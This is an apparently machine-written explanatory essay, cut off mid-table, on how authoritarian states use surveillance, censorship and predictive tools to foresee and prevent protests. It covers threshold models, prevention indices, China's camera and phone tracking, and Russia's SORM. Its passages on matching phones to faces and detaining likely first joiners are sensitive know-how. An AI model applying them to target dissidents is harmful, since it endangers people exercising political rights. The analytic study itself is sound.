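# How authoritarian states use surveillance and AI to prevent mass unrest

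## Why rulers find it hard to see discontent coming

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Its rulers can still lose power in other ways, including to a crowd too large for the police to handle, so they have reason to find discontent early. The main way they do this is surveillance, the systematic watching and recording of what people do and say. Surveillance includes neighbours reporting to the police, cameras in railway stations, and software that scans messages. Censorship is official control over what people may publish, read or share. Predictive policing is the use of data to estimate who may offend or protest, or where.

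Authoritarian governments use these tools largely for preventive repression, which stops a protest before it happens, for example by detaining the organisers or closing a square. Suppression is action against a protest already under way, such as arrests or shooting. Rulers generally prefer prevention, since attacking a crowd can bring more people onto the streets.

Elected governments use the same tools. The political scientist Xu Xu reports in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that by 2015 at least 30 countries, more than half of them autocracies, had used digital surveillance to spy on citizens. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) note in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that democracies also use the internet, social media and AI to control people, though less on average than dictatorships. But elected leaders have less need of surveillance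 to find out what citizens think. As Xu (2020) points out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, they learn this from free speech, a critical press and competitive elections. An authoritarian ruler has shut down most of those channels, or frightened people out of using them honestly.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma, in a 1998 book. Wintrobe (2001) later described it as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say or do anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to be afraid. Repression therefore deprives him of the information he needs to decide whom to repress and when.

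*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist leader of Romania. In August 1968 he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia to tens of thousands of cheering people in central Bucharest. In late 1989 he spoke from a balcony over the same square, condemning unrest in the city of Timișoara. The crowd, which party officials had hastily assembled, jeered, and video of the event shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

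They then ask whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows, using a simple mathematical model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with a probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive, because more people cheer out of fear. If p is the chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, then the chance after the cheering is

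p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler believes there is a 40% chance he is popular, and that crowds always cheer a popular ruler. In a mild regime, where crowds would cheer an unpopular ruler only 10% of the time, seeing them cheer should raise his estimate to about 87%. In a harsh regime, where they would cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, it should raise his estimate to only about 43%, so he learns almost nothing from it.

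The ruler now has to decide whether to mobilise the security forces. In the model, mobilising always saves him, but it uses resources that are wasted if there is no threat. In a mild regime he can safely hold back, because the opposition also believes the cheers and stays home. In a very harsh regime he always mobilises, because he cannot trust the cheers and his large standing police force means that mobilising takes few extra resources. He is at risk between these extremes, if he was never very likely to be popular. He may then believe the cheers and hold back while the opposition bets that they are false and revolts, and he sometimes loses power this way, as Ceaușescu did.

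Wintrobe's conclusion needs softening, because a harsher state is not necessarily less secure. The police who frighten people into feigning support can also break up protests, but the ruler loses the ability to tell when he needs them. In a model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a managed election, with some real competition and some fraud, can help him by changing what the opposition believes. If he wins, opponents conclude that he is probably popular enough to survive a challenge, so they stay home and he keeps power without mobilising. If he loses, they mount a challenge that removes him. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland both had to step down after losing votes they had allowed. All of this is theory, and the model leaves out a good deal (it treats the opposition as a single player, for example), but it shows how better information would help a ruler avoid needless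 mobilisations and miss fewer threats.

### Why revolutions surprise almost everyone

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting a regime that one privately opposes. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) seeks to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised the world, even though historians later found many causes for each.

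Iran is the most instructive of the three, because powerful organisations were watching it closely. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that the country was an island of stability. The Soviet Union backed the Shah until his last few weeks in power. The Shah himself believed in June 1978 that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement from exile and predicted victory in public, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the uprising. In December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Better spies would not have helped much, since even the leader of the revolution did not know how many people were ready to join it.

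Kuran's explanation starts from what one person gains and loses by taking a side. Let x be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of the public that they expect to side with it openly. Supporting either camp brings rewards, such as company and protection, that grow with the size of the camp. Call these rewards opp(S) for the opposition and gov(1 − S) for the government. People also value their integrity, N, which is greater the closer their public position is to their private one. A person comes out against the government when

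opp(S) + N(x) > gov(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

A person's protest threshold is the value of S, the number of others already protesting, at which they join. People with strong private objections have lower thresholds. A frightening police force raises everyone's threshold by making open opposition more dangerous, even if no one's private opinions change. The streets stay quiet and the government looks secure. Then a minor event raises S slightly, a few people join, their presence draws in others, and private opposition that built up over years becomes public within weeks.

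This explanation is hard to test. Nobody measured private opinion before these revolutions, so almost any surprise can be attributed to falsified preferences afterwards. But the theory makes some claims that could have proved wrong. If people cared only about ending up on the winning side, the Shah's supporters should all have deserted him as soon as he looked like losing. Kuran's model implies that the least committed would leave first and the sincere royalists last, and some royalists did hold out at great danger to themselves after he had gone.

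### The crowd of one hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had modeled such chain reactions a decade earlier in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for a third, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

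Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with a second person whose threshold is 2. The instigator breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below r, and a share r has joined so far, then a share F(r) will have joined at the next step. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. With realistic threshold distributions, a small change in the distribution can make the stopping point jump. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation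 passed roughly 12.2.

In *Now out of never* (1991), Kuran applied this reasoning to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, arguing that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about how close an uprising was.

Small differences like these make unrest very hard for a ruler to foresee. Even an honest opinion poll, if it reported only averages, would not distinguish the crowd that ends with 100 rioters from the crowd that ends with one. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. About half of those crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because nobody with a threshold of 0, or nobody with a threshold of 1, happened to be there. The same city could therefore stay calm one day and riot on another without any change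 in its people's grievances.

The other implication, that removing a few early joiners can stop a crowd, is more useful to the police. In Granovetter's square, detaining the person with threshold 60 would still leave 60 people rioting, while detaining the person with threshold 1 would leave only one. A government that can identify the few people who would go first does not need to find, frighten or persuade the rest, who go home without learning how many others felt the same way.

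It is unclear how far this applies to real crowds. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran it with people who occasionally act against their thresholds, at an average error rate of about 3% in the main simulations. They simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and the bell curve at its tipping point. When everyone followed their threshold strictly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With occasional errors, every crowd reached full participation, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and bridged the gap that had held the others back. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation faster, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

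These results come from computer simulations, not real protests, but they weaken the case for relying on removing instigators. Where discontent is strong and the crowd is large, someone else may step forward. Arresting the likely first movers should work best when groups are small or most people care only mildly. The arithmetic also holds everyone else's threshold for joining fixed, but a detention that angers the neighbours lowers theirs. This is one reason a government wants to know exactly whom to detain.

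### The older answer: human informers

Before computers, a ruler who wanted to know what people said in private had to place someone in the room. East Germany went further in doing this than any other state. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informers when it collapsed, according to the historian Gary Bruce in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014). Together they made up about one in every 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80. Xu, following the historian Jens Gieseke, gives nearly the same totals, over 90,000 staff and nearly 170,000 informers. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of informers in 1989 at 189,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 174,000. The Gestapo had about 7,000 employees before the war, for a population more than three times as large.

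The Stasi had roughly one full-time employee for every 175 of East Germany's 16 million inhabitants, counting clerks and night watchmen. Few governments could pay for that many staff. The surveillance also required a great deal of routine work. In 1987, officers in the outlying rural district of Perleberg held 2,787 meetings with informers and collected more than 5,000 written reports.

The Stasi's informer network was of poor quality, for reasons Bruce documents from the files. Officers earned promotions and bonuses partly for the number of informers they recruited and met, so they recruited whoever was easiest to get. About 30,000 informers only lent their homes for secret meetings. Another 33,000 or so reported on the general mood, but they were typically officials whose loyalty was well known. Roughly half of all informers already belonged to the ruling party, compared with one in five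 adults in the population. The Stasi's own leaders complained about this, because people watched their words around known party members.

Some Stasi informers worked under pressure. Officers recruited a former concentration camp guard by threatening to expose his past, and kept a reluctant teacher reporting by asking whether he liked his job. Erich Mielke, who headed the Stasi for over thirty years, warned in 1958 guidelines that coercion had damaged the organisation, but officers went on collecting compromising material on potential recruits. Tips from the public could also be unreliable. A 70-year-old man reported his cleaning lady as a Western spy, and the Stasi investigated for a year before finding that she had turned down his advances.

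The informers did not solve the ruler's information problem either. Gehlbach and colleagues cite the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that East Germans themselves generally understood how widespread discontent was only after people had protested. Informers can record what people say, but where everyone suspects informers are present, people mostly say what they think is safe. The suspicion also damages trust between neighbours and colleagues.

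Digital surveillance avoids some of the faults of human informants. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance* argues that it removes the risk of informants settling personal scores or asking for favours, and that people are often careless online because nothing reminds them that they are being watched. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* argues that good data on individuals lets a ruler arrest determined opponents and spend less on everybody else. Without such data, a ruler cannot tell determined opponents from mild ones and has to buy general goodwill with public spending.

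It is less clear that this ends the dictator's dilemma. People who know that software reads their messages have the same reason to misrepresent their views online as they once had in front of a party member. In Xu's own experiment, digital surveillance made Chinese students less willing to speak out. A government therefore probably learns most from people who forget they are being watched, and from records that are hard to fake, such as where a phone goes each day and which other phones it calls.

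## Preventing a protest versus suppressing one

In March 2011 the government of Zimbabwe learned that the opposition planned to march. It mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds while journalists filmed them. The United States expressed concern about the arrests, but imposed new sanctions over the shootings. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) use these episodes to introduce a model of when regimes choose prevention. They also introduce what they believe is the first global monthly index of prevention.

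### The blocking cutoff

A government that hears rumours of a protest has to decide what to do before it knows whether they are true. Closing a square or cutting off the internet disrupts trade, ties up police and annoys people who never meant to protest. Call this cost c. A protest that goes ahead costs the regime L, which includes the risk that it grows into a revolution. If the regime puts the probability of a protest at p, then doing nothing costs it pL on average, so it should block when

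p > c/L.

With c = 2 and L = 10, the cutoff is 0.2. The regime closes the square if it estimates a 30% chance of a protest and leaves it open if it estimates a 10% chance. If new equipment cuts the cost of blocking to 0.5, the cutoff drops to 0.05 and the regime closes the square in both cases. If blocking works, the only protests that still happen are those the regime gave a 5% chance or less, so they will look unexpected even if it was watching closely.

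Better information lets a regime target its closures, whereas a lower blocking cost leads it to close squares everywhere. Suppose that 100 towns each have a 10% chance of a protest this weekend, and the regime cannot tell where the protests will be. At the original blocking cost of 2, it blocks nowhere, and the roughly ten protests cost it 100. If blocking costs only 0.5, it closes the squares in all 100 towns at a total cost of 50, and about 90 of those closures are pointless. If blocking still costs 2 but a warning system picks out 20 towns, eight of which have a protest coming, the chance of a protest is 40% in those towns and 2.5% in the other 80, where two protests remain. The regime then blocks only the 20 towns, with 12 pointless closures and a total cost of 60, including the two protests it doesn't prevent.

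Cheaper prevention lowers the estimated probability of protest at which a regime acts. Better information leaves that cutoff where it is and moves the estimates closer to 0 or 1. Surveillance technology often does both, and the two changes can have opposite effects on ordinary people. For example, a regime that already closes every square could use good warnings to reopen most of them. Any cutoff still produces some false alarms and some missed protests, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) calls the "calibration dilemma".

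### When the opposition knows about the cutoff

This arithmetic treats p as fixed, although organisers know that the regime is watching and plan around it. In the model of Andirin and colleagues, citizens either have a grievance or do not. If they do, an opposition can announce a protest in public, plan one in secret, or do nothing. Announcing takes no effort, but the regime always hears about it. Secret planning takes effort, and the regime picks up only clues, such as intercepted messages or reports from infiltrators. The regime then applies its cutoff.

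An announced protest is certain to happen unless the regime blocks it, so a regime will block it if its cutoff, the probability of protest above which it acts, is below 1. The opposition therefore announces protests only where blocking them would harm the regime at least as much as the protests themselves. Elsewhere it plans in secret if the chance of staying below the cutoff is worth the effort, and otherwise gives up. A list of repressive acts would miss the most effective repression, because when the opposition gives up the regime has nobody to arrest and no square to close.

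Andirin and colleagues therefore try to measure how willing a regime is to block protests, which they call its preventiveness and define as 1 − c/L (or zero if c exceeds L). In the example above, a lower c raises preventiveness from 0.8 to 0.95. Outsiders cannot observe c or L directly, but they can see whether protests are predictable. If everyone knew a protest was coming and it still went ahead, the regime must have been willing to let it happen.

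Counting protests would not show how preventive a state is. A country with a protest on half of all days might have a strict regime whose opponents plan one almost every night, or a tolerant regime whose opponents plan one only half the time. The difference is whether anyone saw the protests coming. In a highly preventive state, protests can happen only when the state fails to foresee them. After the 2011 march failed to take place, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe predicted that protest would eventually come and that "the state structure will be caught napping".

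### An index built from travel warnings

Andirin and colleagues used security alerts from Crisis24, a risk management firm, to find out which protests were predictable. The firm's analysts try to warn of disruption before it happens, and its clients use the alerts to plan travel and business. The index uses alerts from 2010 to 2019. It gives a country a 0 for any month in which an alert flagged a protest at least a day ahead, and a 1 for any other month. A separate index of suppression records alerts that mention arrests or violence against protesters.

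They first checked the alerts against natural disasters, which instruments record whether or not a journalist is present. Crisis24 flagged a disaster in 89% of the months in which a country suffered a severe one, compared with 38% for the nearest comparable open database, a collection of US government travel advisories. Crisis24 covers protests less completely. In Iran, 89% of the protests in the alerts also appeared in a list compiled by academic specialists, but the alerts included only 24% of the big-city protests on that list. The gap matters less for this purpose than it might seem, because one well-publicised protest is enough to set a month's score to zero.

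The index also follows known crackdowns reasonably well. Thailand's military government formally lifted martial law in April 2015 but kept similar restrictions, and the index continued to show bouts of prevention for the rest of the year. Across seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule, preventiveness rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression tightened in practice, far more than chance would explain. When measured from the official dates, it rose by only 0.15, which could be due to chance. The larger figure depends on the researchers' judgement of when repression began and ended, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

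For Zimbabwe, the index shows high prevention in the early 2010s, when Robert Mugabe's rule was secure. Later in the decade, the economy declined, legal restraints on dissent weakened and a new leader took over, and both protest and its suppression became more common. The country was repressive throughout, but a count of beatings and shootings alone would have suggested that it became repressive only towards the end.

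### Export prices and sanctions

Andirin and colleagues then studied what makes governments more preventive. They used changes in world commodity prices, which most individual governments cannot influence and which tend to enrich the people in power before anyone else. Across 90 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a 10% rise in the price of a country's exports raised government revenue by about 8% and preventiveness by about 4.5 percentage points. Suppression showed no similar pattern, and neither did preventiveness when the economy as a whole grew. This fits the cutoff, because extra revenue makes blocking easier to afford and power more worth keeping, which lowers c and raises L. The sample includes elected governments, though, so the result is not specifically about dictatorships.

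In the month after a government suppressed a protest, the chance that Western governments or the UN announced sanctions over human rights or democracy rose from a baseline of about 0.65% to roughly 1.2%. The data showed no such rise after months of high prevention. But sanctions are rare and these estimates are imprecise, so the two forms of repression could still draw the same response. Outsiders do notice prevention. Alerts from the campaign group Human Rights Watch mentioned police deployments, press restrictions and similar measures more often in preventive months. But governments can more easily deny repression when someone disappears mysteriously, or when they ban gatherings in the name of public health, than when soldiers are filmed shooting.

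Penalising only suppression gives the regime a perverse incentive to prevent more protests. L includes the regime's losses from suppressing a protest, so a penalty for suppression raises L. Suppose the regime in the earlier example suppresses half of all protests and sanctions add 10 to its losses each time. If it keeps suppressing half, L rises from 10 to 15 and the cutoff falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. The regime now closes squares where it sees a 15% chance of a protest, which it used to leave open. As a result, fewer people are shot, but fewer are able to protest. Penalising only prevention raises c, so the regime lets more protests through and has more of them to suppress.

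Cuba shows how sanctions could give governments a reason to prevent protests rather than suppress them. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions after security forces violently suppressed protests in July, but not after agents and government supporters confined dissidents to their homes in November to stop another protest. It is much harder to show that any government has switched methods because of sanctions. Andirin and colleagues prove that governments substitute one method for the other in their model, but they warn that a negative correlation between prevention and suppression in the data would not establish this.

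### What a quiet month can hide

The index can overstate how much a regime prevents protest. A month without a predicted protest scores 1 whether the regime was ready to block everything, the opposition preferred to plan in secret, or people had little to protest about. Adding web searches, news reports and Twitter posts to the forecasts barely changed the scores, but the police may have information that is missing from these sources. The index can also understate prevention. Its protest dates come from alerts issued beforehand, so a march that organisers announced and police then blocked could count as one that the regime allowed. The index does not record methods, so it cannot show whether cameras, informers or fear prevented protests. The data end in 2019, before large language models were in wide use.

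Regimes also hide repression, which distorts any measure based on visible acts. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of political killings each year under Brazil's military dictatorship with the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that censors banned, from 1964 to 1979. The regime concealed the killings, which a truth commission counted in a 2014 report, but hardly bothered to hide the book bans. The correlation was −0.45, so years in which censors banned a smaller share of books tended to have more killings. With only 16 years of data this is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to distrust apparent declines in repression.

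Their remedy is to estimate total repression from visible repression and opinion polls. If q is the public's approval of the opposition before visible repression, q′ is its approval afterwards, and V is the share of days with visible repression, then their index is

R = 1 − V(q − q′)/(1 − q).

For Russia from 2020 to 2025, this method gives rising visible repression and total repression (R) close to its maximum throughout. The formula makes such a high total almost inevitable for any country whose polls move slowly. If approval fell from 30% to 28% in a month with visible repression on 40% of days, R would be about 0.99. The polls also come from VCIOM, a firm with ties to the Russian state. Titova and colleagues present the Russian figures as a proof of concept, which seems right.

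### When technology helps both sides

Mobile phones help organisers gather a crowd, but they also help the police find the organisers. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, ask which effect is stronger. In their game, a government chooses how much effort to put into prevention while an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising, and neither sees the other's choice first. Better technology, t, makes both tasks easier.

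In their worked example, the government's effort r is the probability that it stops the opposition from organising, and the opposition's effort e is the probability that it brings the government down if it does organise. The costs are r²/2t and e²/2t, and each side gets 1 for winning. The government's best choice is r = te, so it works harder against a more active opposition. The opposition's best choice is e = t(1 − r), so it tries less when it expects to be stopped. Solving these equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and e = t/(1 + t²), and the government falls with probability e(1 − r).

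| Technology (t) | Government stops the group from organising | Group wins if it organises | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Early improvements in technology put the government in more danger. Past a turning point at about 0.58, further improvements make it safer, and eventually the opposition starts to give up. Prevention rises throughout, even if the technology helps only the organisers, because the government works harder to stop a stronger opponent. The government is still worse off in that case, so it has reason to ban a messaging app that mainly helps organisers and to welcome facial recognition, which mainly helps the police.

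The prediction is therefore more prevention and fewer organised opposition movements like Solidarity in Poland. If that is right, counts of killings and torture may be falling partly because there are fewer crowds to attack. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a later summary, Dragu and Lupu point to Egypt. Hosni Mubarak's government, which a protest movement brought down in 2011, was poor at digital surveillance. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's has invested heavily in it and has faced no comparable movement. The case is suggestive, but the security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, which must have deterred people too.

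The turning point is hard to use because t has no units and nobody can say where a given country sits on the scale. The game combines easier blocking and better information in a single number, although they have different effects on how many people a regime bothers needlessly. It also assumes an organised group that the government can stop early. The crowds in Kuran's account of revolutions often had no such group behind them, so even if the game is right about organised opposition, a government could still be exposed to an uprising that nobody planned.

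## Collecting the data: cameras, phones, networks and neighbourhood reports

To estimate the chance of a protest, or to find the people likely to start one, a government needs records of where people go, whom they meet and what they say. It also needs a way to link each record to a person, because the police can do little with an image of someone in a square until they know who it is.

Much of the public evidence on China comes from official notices for surveillance purchases. In 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, analysed some 76,000 of them, dated from 2004 to May 2020. The notices show what local officials wanted and often what they bought, but not whether it worked. The evidence on Russia is mostly laws and technical regulations, and leaks fill some of the gaps for both countries.

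### Cameras and faces

Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored photographs. In China these photographs are easy to obtain because compulsory identity cards include them. The software reports a match when the two sets of numbers are close enough, and the operator decides how close that is. In July 2019 a Communist Party committee in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold up to 999 watchlists, each with its own alarm threshold.

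Clear images of faces are harder to get in some places than others. Officials in Xiqiao, a township in southern China, ranked checkpoints where people queue as the best places to capture faces, and pavements and scenic spots as the worst. In 2019 they planned 300 facial recognition cameras for places such as bus stations, kindergartens and restaurants, on top of more than 1,100 ordinary ones. Other places bought far fewer facial recognition cameras. Chongxin county in the north-west sought nearly 400 cameras that year but listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple. However, the software can use images from any camera with a sharp enough picture, so these lists understate what police could do later.

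Facial recognition software has trouble with faces filmed at an angle, and people can disguise themselves. One county asked for an algorithm that could spot wigs and fake moustaches. At Shijiachi, a housing complex in eastern China, residents who had to scan their faces to get in propped the doors open.

### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the missing camera count

China built its camera network through national campaigns. Skynet began in 2005 under the Ministry of Public Security and concentrated on cities. Nine party and state bodies launched Sharp Eyes in 2015 to cover the countryside and connect cameras that different offices already owned, as ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* explains. The target was full coverage of "key public spaces" by the end of 2020. Official documents gave unrest as one reason, warning that easier travel and communication let people from different places band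 together and assemble illegally.

Sharp Eyes can be modest in practice. The South China Morning Post's *China's Sharp Eyes surveillance system puts the security focus on public shaming* describes a Sichuan village where the control room had 16 screens. When a man set fire to a pile of rubbish, a voice over a loudspeaker called him by name and told him to put it out.

The Chinese state also wants access to cameras it does not own. The State Council's regulation on public security video systems took effect in April 2025, and the Beijing police then told shopping centres, schools, hospitals, parks and transport operators to register their systems. Police learn from registration where a camera is and who runs it, but registration alone does not give them live footage.

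Nobody outside the government seems to know how many surveillance cameras China has. Shen's *“Skynet”, China's massive video surveillance network* reports that before 2020, state media put the number in Skynet at more than 20 million. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit projected that China would have 540 million of the world's billion or so surveillance cameras by the end of 2021. Chinascope, which reports that projection, also gives a later estimate of 626 million. The Skynet figure is probably much lower than IHS Markit's because it covers only cameras in a police programme, while IHS Markit's covers surveillance cameras of every kind.

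The often-repeated figure of 700 million surveillance cameras in China is unreliable. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, loosely credits it to IHS Markit and assigns all of those cameras to Skynet. It divides the total by China's population to get 494.25 cameras per 1,000 people, then multiplies that rate by each city's population to get a "count" for the city. Its figure for Beijing, 11,168,320, is therefore the national average scaled to the city's population, not a count of cameras there. The 2019 specifications for Beijing's own Sharp Eyes sharing platform called for about 200,000 cameras with room for a million, though the platform did not cover every shop camera. News reports still repeat the national total without a source, and KrASIA reported that the research firm IDC once forecast 2.76 billion cameras by 2022.

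Local documents are more reliable. In 2026 the procurement centre of Shanghai's Jiading district sought a supplier to rent 804 street video feeds to one subdistrict.

### Phones

Mobile networks can roughly locate every phone connected to them. China requires people to register their numbers under their real names, so phone companies can link a phone's location to a named person. During the pandemic, the health codes that people needed to move around used location data from state telecom companies. The journalist Liza Lin told the news site The Markup that police had previously reserved such close tracking for people of interest to them.

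Local police don't always get this data, because phone companies often dislike sharing it. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, The New York Times, 2019) reports that many forces bought their own scanners instead. An IMSI catcher collects the identification code of every SIM card nearby, and a Wi-Fi sniffer picks up similar codes from the phones themselves.

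If police cannot look up who owns a phone from its code, they can match the code to a face. Suppose 50 phones are in range when a camera records someone at a gate, and one of them is probably theirs. If each of the other 49 has a 2% chance of being there the next time the face appears, about one wrong phone will be left after the second sighting and almost certainly none after the third. The method would not work for a couple who always go out together, or for anyone who leaves their phone at home.

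Police tried matching phones to faces at the gates of an apartment complex in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, in April 2019. In four days, scanners detected more than 67,000 phones and cameras picked out about 8,700 faces. The system made about 3,000 matches, with varying confidence, covering roughly a third of the faces and fewer than one in twenty of the phones. The result was modest, but four days is a short time, and the system would have improved as people came and went. After a newspaper asked surveillance companies about the system, a crew took the equipment down.

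Avoiding phones helps people evade police, but only to a limited extent. The lawyer and activist Xu Zhiyong hid without a phone for nearly two months before police found him in February 2020. He went out to exercise and eat, and outsiders have been unable to establish whether a camera led police to him.

### Internet traffic and Russia's SORM

Ordinary network equipment reads only the address on each packet of data. Deep packet inspection reads further into the packet, so it can tell video from messaging, log who visited a site or block the connection. Encryption hides the text of a message but usually leaves its time, its size and the addresses at both ends visible.

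Russia built interception into its communications networks. Its System for Operative Investigative Activities (SORM, from the Russian initials) began with telephone calls in the 1990s and later took in internet traffic and social media. Each network operator must install equipment with a direct line to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency. An officer at a control panel can search by phone number, name, location, email address or username. Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) explains that the network operator cannot see whom the FSB is watching. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that SORM keeps no logs of searches, which makes misuse almost impossible to investigate.

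The authorities can also use SORM to search past communications. The 2016 Yarovaya law required companies to keep the content of messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for longer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia expands online control, monitors private messages* (2026) reports that platforms must now keep messages for three years, but it relies on a Ukrainian government body, which is not a neutral source in wartime.

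The 2016 law also obliges companies to help the FSB decode encrypted messages, but a service that doesn't hold its users' keys has nothing useful to hand over. AppleInsider's *Russia orders Apple to surrender users' messages on demand* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Russia put Apple and Microsoft on its register of companies that must surrender messages on request. This does not mean that either has complied. A virtual private network (VPN) hides some browsing from the internet provider by sending traffic through an encrypted tunnel, but the FSB can still see that someone is using one.

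SORM's main value may be in linking phone numbers, SIM cards, devices, accounts and places. Timofei Dubrovskikh, a digital rights researcher interviewed in The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system*, says this matters more than reading messages. In China, the company Geedge Networks is developing tools that would use similar data to estimate a person's political risk, according to leaked documents described by the campaign group HRIC (2026).

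Since April 2026 the FSB has been able to demand free copies of any organisation's databases. This probably matters more than a separate new order, which set out how organisations with their own blocks of internet addresses, potentially including banks and universities, should connect to SORM. Several news outlets, including Meduza, reported in May 2026 that the order had widened the data SORM collects, but Meduza's *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore* later found that telecom operators had already been sending all of that data under a 2018 order.

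Some Russian internet providers appear not to have installed SORM, the FSB's surveillance system, as the law requires. Meduza's *Russia's digital ministry expands the list of user data* (2026) noted that a moratorium on inspections has kept officials from checking which operators have installed it. An operator can get a licence by submitting an approved plan showing where the equipment is or will be. The ministry now wants to refuse licences to anyone not yet connected, according to The Moscow Times' *Authorities will stop licensing internet providers not connected to the FSB's surveillance system* (2026). That proposal would make little sense if every provider already complied.

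### Accounts, payments and tickets

Chinese platforms tie accounts to phone numbers, which can be traced to the name on the SIM registration. Police in Fujian wanted their Wi-Fi sniffers to link a passing phone to its owner's accounts on shopping sites and on WeChat, the main messaging app. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) drew on millions of leaked police files from Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. One system there held information on WeChat groups, relatives and tip-offs.

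People reveal opinions on these platforms without writing anything. In September 2026 Max, Russia's state-backed messenger, changed its privacy policy to cover how users interact with channels, including which ones they join and leave (The Moscow Times, *State messenger Max has begun tracking Russians' likes and comments*, 2026). The policy shows that Max may collect this information, but it is weaker evidence that the FSB is reading it.

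Payment and booking records are easier to use because they usually identify the customer. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia has ordered banks to install SORM by 2027. The FSB is also due to get round-the-clock access to the customer data of cryptocurrency exchanges in March 2027, according to Meduza's *Russia's FSB gets round-the-clock access to crypto exchange customer data* (2026). In China, a contractor called Shenfenbao had live records from about 1,200 hotels in the city of Xiamen. When Mozur and Krolik visited, a salesman searched for a very common name and found three guests, with their room numbers, check-in times and ethnicity.

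People can leave gaps in the data by paying cash, staying with a friend or travelling on a ticket that somebody else bought. Police in Xinjiang have closed some of these gaps by making drivers swipe an identity card to buy fuel.

### Grid workers

Chinese local governments employ grid workers partly to learn about grievances that tickets and cameras don't record, such as anger over the heating in a block of flats. The workers note who has moved in, what residents complain about, which community groups are active and whether an unexpected visitor, such as a journalist, has turned up. They know whose home they visited, so their reports include names. In 2016 the mayor of Guangzhou said that a worker with 200 families could roughly remember who was who within a month and know the basics about each family in about three months.

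Neighbourhood reports contain a lot of padding, as did those from Stasi informers, whom officers often recruited to fill quotas. The Ürümqi files show officials trying to weed out "filler" tips that police and residents had submitted to push up their numbers. A grid worker may also have good reason to leave out a complaint that makes their own district look badly run.

### Joining the records

Data fusion means combining records from separate sources into one file per person. It works through a joining key, an identifier that appears in every source or that police can look up from what does appear. Suppose a woman visits another city and leaves these records in a day:

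| Record | Identifier | How police find the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Train, 07:40, carriage 4, seat 12A | Identity number | Already in the record |
| Phone scanner at the station exit, 09:12 | SIM code | Phone company's register |
| Camera at the station exit, 09:12 | Face | Identity card photographs |
| Licence plate reader, 09:30 | Number plate of a friend's car | Vehicle register, which gives the friend |
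| Hotel desk, 18:05 | Identity number | Already in the record |

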